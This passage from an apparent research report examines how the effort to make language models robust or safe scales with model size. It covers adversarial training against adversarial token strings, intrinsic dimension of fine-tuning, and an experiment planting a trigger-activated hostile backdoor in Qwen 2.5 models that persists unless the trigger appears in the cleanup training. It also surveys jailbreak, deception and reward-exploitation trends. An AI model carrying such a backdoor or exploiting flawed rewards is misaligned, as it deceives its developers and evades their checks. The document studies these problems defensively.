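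An older dataset gives a similar exponent for a different kind of change. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned Pythia models into classifiers, for example to detect spam, and attacked them by adding to the input a short string of tokens chosen to make them give the wrong answer. They then used adversarial training, which repeatedly trains a model on successful attacks labelled with the correct answers.

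Canale reanalysed the results for eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The target was to bring the attack's success rate on spam detection down to 10% without losing more than two points of ordinary accuracy. The compute needed grew with an exponent of 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. The largest classifier spent about 0.03% as much compute on this defence as on its pretraining, against 0.3% for the smallest. But it has about 340 times as many parameters, so its defence still took roughly

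340^0.60 ≈ 33

times as much compute. This is what an exponent below 1 looks like in practice.

Howe and colleagues had reached the same conclusion, that larger models are more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient in adversarial training. The exponent is less certain, because the smallest model was trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and the training attacks strengthened more slowly for the small models. Canale thinks this probably made the small models appear to need more compute than they do, which made the estimated exponent too low. Among the four smallest sizes, which had the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

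The exponent also depends on the training method. When classifiers were trained against random strings instead, no classifier of any size reached the target, so the effort needed could not be compared.

Effort can also measure resistance to an attacker. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that breaking larger Qwen 2.5 models with prompts took much more compute, although the attacks eventually succeeded about as often at every size. Some of that extra compute is due to running a larger model. Howe and colleagues found that attacks on their Qwen 2.5 classifiers needed similar numbers of steps at every size, but each step took more compute on the larger ones. That slows an attacker down, but it doesn't mean that the larger model is harder to fool with a given number of attempts.

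### Why larger models might need fewer examples

Larger models may need fewer examples because fine-tuning has less to change in them. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested how few adjustable numbers are enough to teach a pretrained model a task. They froze the original weights θ₀ and trained only a short list of *d* numbers, which a fixed random projection P spread across all the weights:

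new weights = θ₀ + P(d trained numbers)

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest *d* that reaches 90% of full fine-tuning's performance. For example, if full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the restricted version has to reach 76.5%.

RoBERTa's intrinsic dimension was 896 for the base version and 207 for the large version on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Across a wider set of models, those with more parameters tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension. Intrinsic dimension also fell steadily as a RoBERTa model was pretrained from scratch, so more pretraining seems to have a similar effect to greater size.

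This fits the finding that larger models need fewer corrective examples, but only indirectly. Aghajanyan and colleagues counted adjustable numbers rather than training examples, and they studied ordinary language tasks in models that are small by current standards.

If the explanation is right, it should apply to harmful training too. A model that needs few examples to stop giving risky answers may also need few to start giving them. Canale measured only corrections, but two other findings suggest the same. Bowen and colleagues found that larger models usually learned more from the same amount of poisoned data, and Ji and colleagues saw a fast early decline in larger models. A direct test would start with equally safe models of several sizes and count the examples needed to bring each to the same rate of harmful answers.

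### Removing a planted behaviour

Knowing what to remove can matter more than model size. In another part of the pilot, Canale planted a harmless backdoor in five instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which made them give a fixed hostile reply whenever a trigger appeared. Canale then tried to remove the backdoor by training the models further on ordinary requests with good answers.

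When half of the training requests contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor at every size. When none did, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at all five sizes except 3 billion parameters, so there was no clear trend with size. It probably survived because examples without the trigger don't contradict it, which is also why backdoors are easy to plant.

The backdoor in this experiment may have been unusually hard to remove because Canale stored it in a separate set of added weights and froze them, so later training could counteract it but not erase it. Each model size also had only one run. The result is still a reason for caution about using effort to measure resistance, because a developer who tests only without the trigger would see nothing wrong and conclude that no effort was needed.

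### Earlier trends by type of behaviour

In Canale's survey of earlier research, the direction of the trend with model size varies even within a single type of behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Worse or harder to control in larger models | Better or easier to control in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | Fewer bad examples in the prompt are enough to mislead the model | Models trained with human feedback are harder for testers to break |
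| Truthfulness | The largest pretrained models give the least truthful answers | Models judge their own certainty better |
| Deception and backdoors | Planted backdoors survive safety training best | Less deception escapes a sufficiently accurate lie detector |
| Exploiting flawed rewards | More capable agents often exploit the flaws more | A 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimizes less than a 1-billion one |

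Some of these entries simplify the research behind them. Canale correctly lists adversarial training as more sample-efficient in larger models, but Howe and colleagues also found that size alone did not reliably make models more robust before such training. On film reviews, their attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, one model was easier to fool than another with less than a fiftieth as many parameters. They also found that attacks succeed more often when attacker and defender both double their compute, though the increase is smaller for larger models. The survey also lists larger models as more susceptible to poisoning, but Bowen and colleagues found that larger Gemma 2 models were less susceptible.

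The entry on truthfulness conflicts with Canale's own measurements, in which false answers became much rarer as models got larger. Both use questions from TruthfulQA, but the models come from different generations, and Canale gave them only two answers to choose from. Trends like this can evidently change with the models and the test format.

Most of the surveyed studies measure how often a behaviour occurs or how often an attack succeeds. Canale found no earlier study that directly measured how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target changes as models grow. The closest data came from adversarial training, where larger models took fewer examples to make safe, but not less compute.
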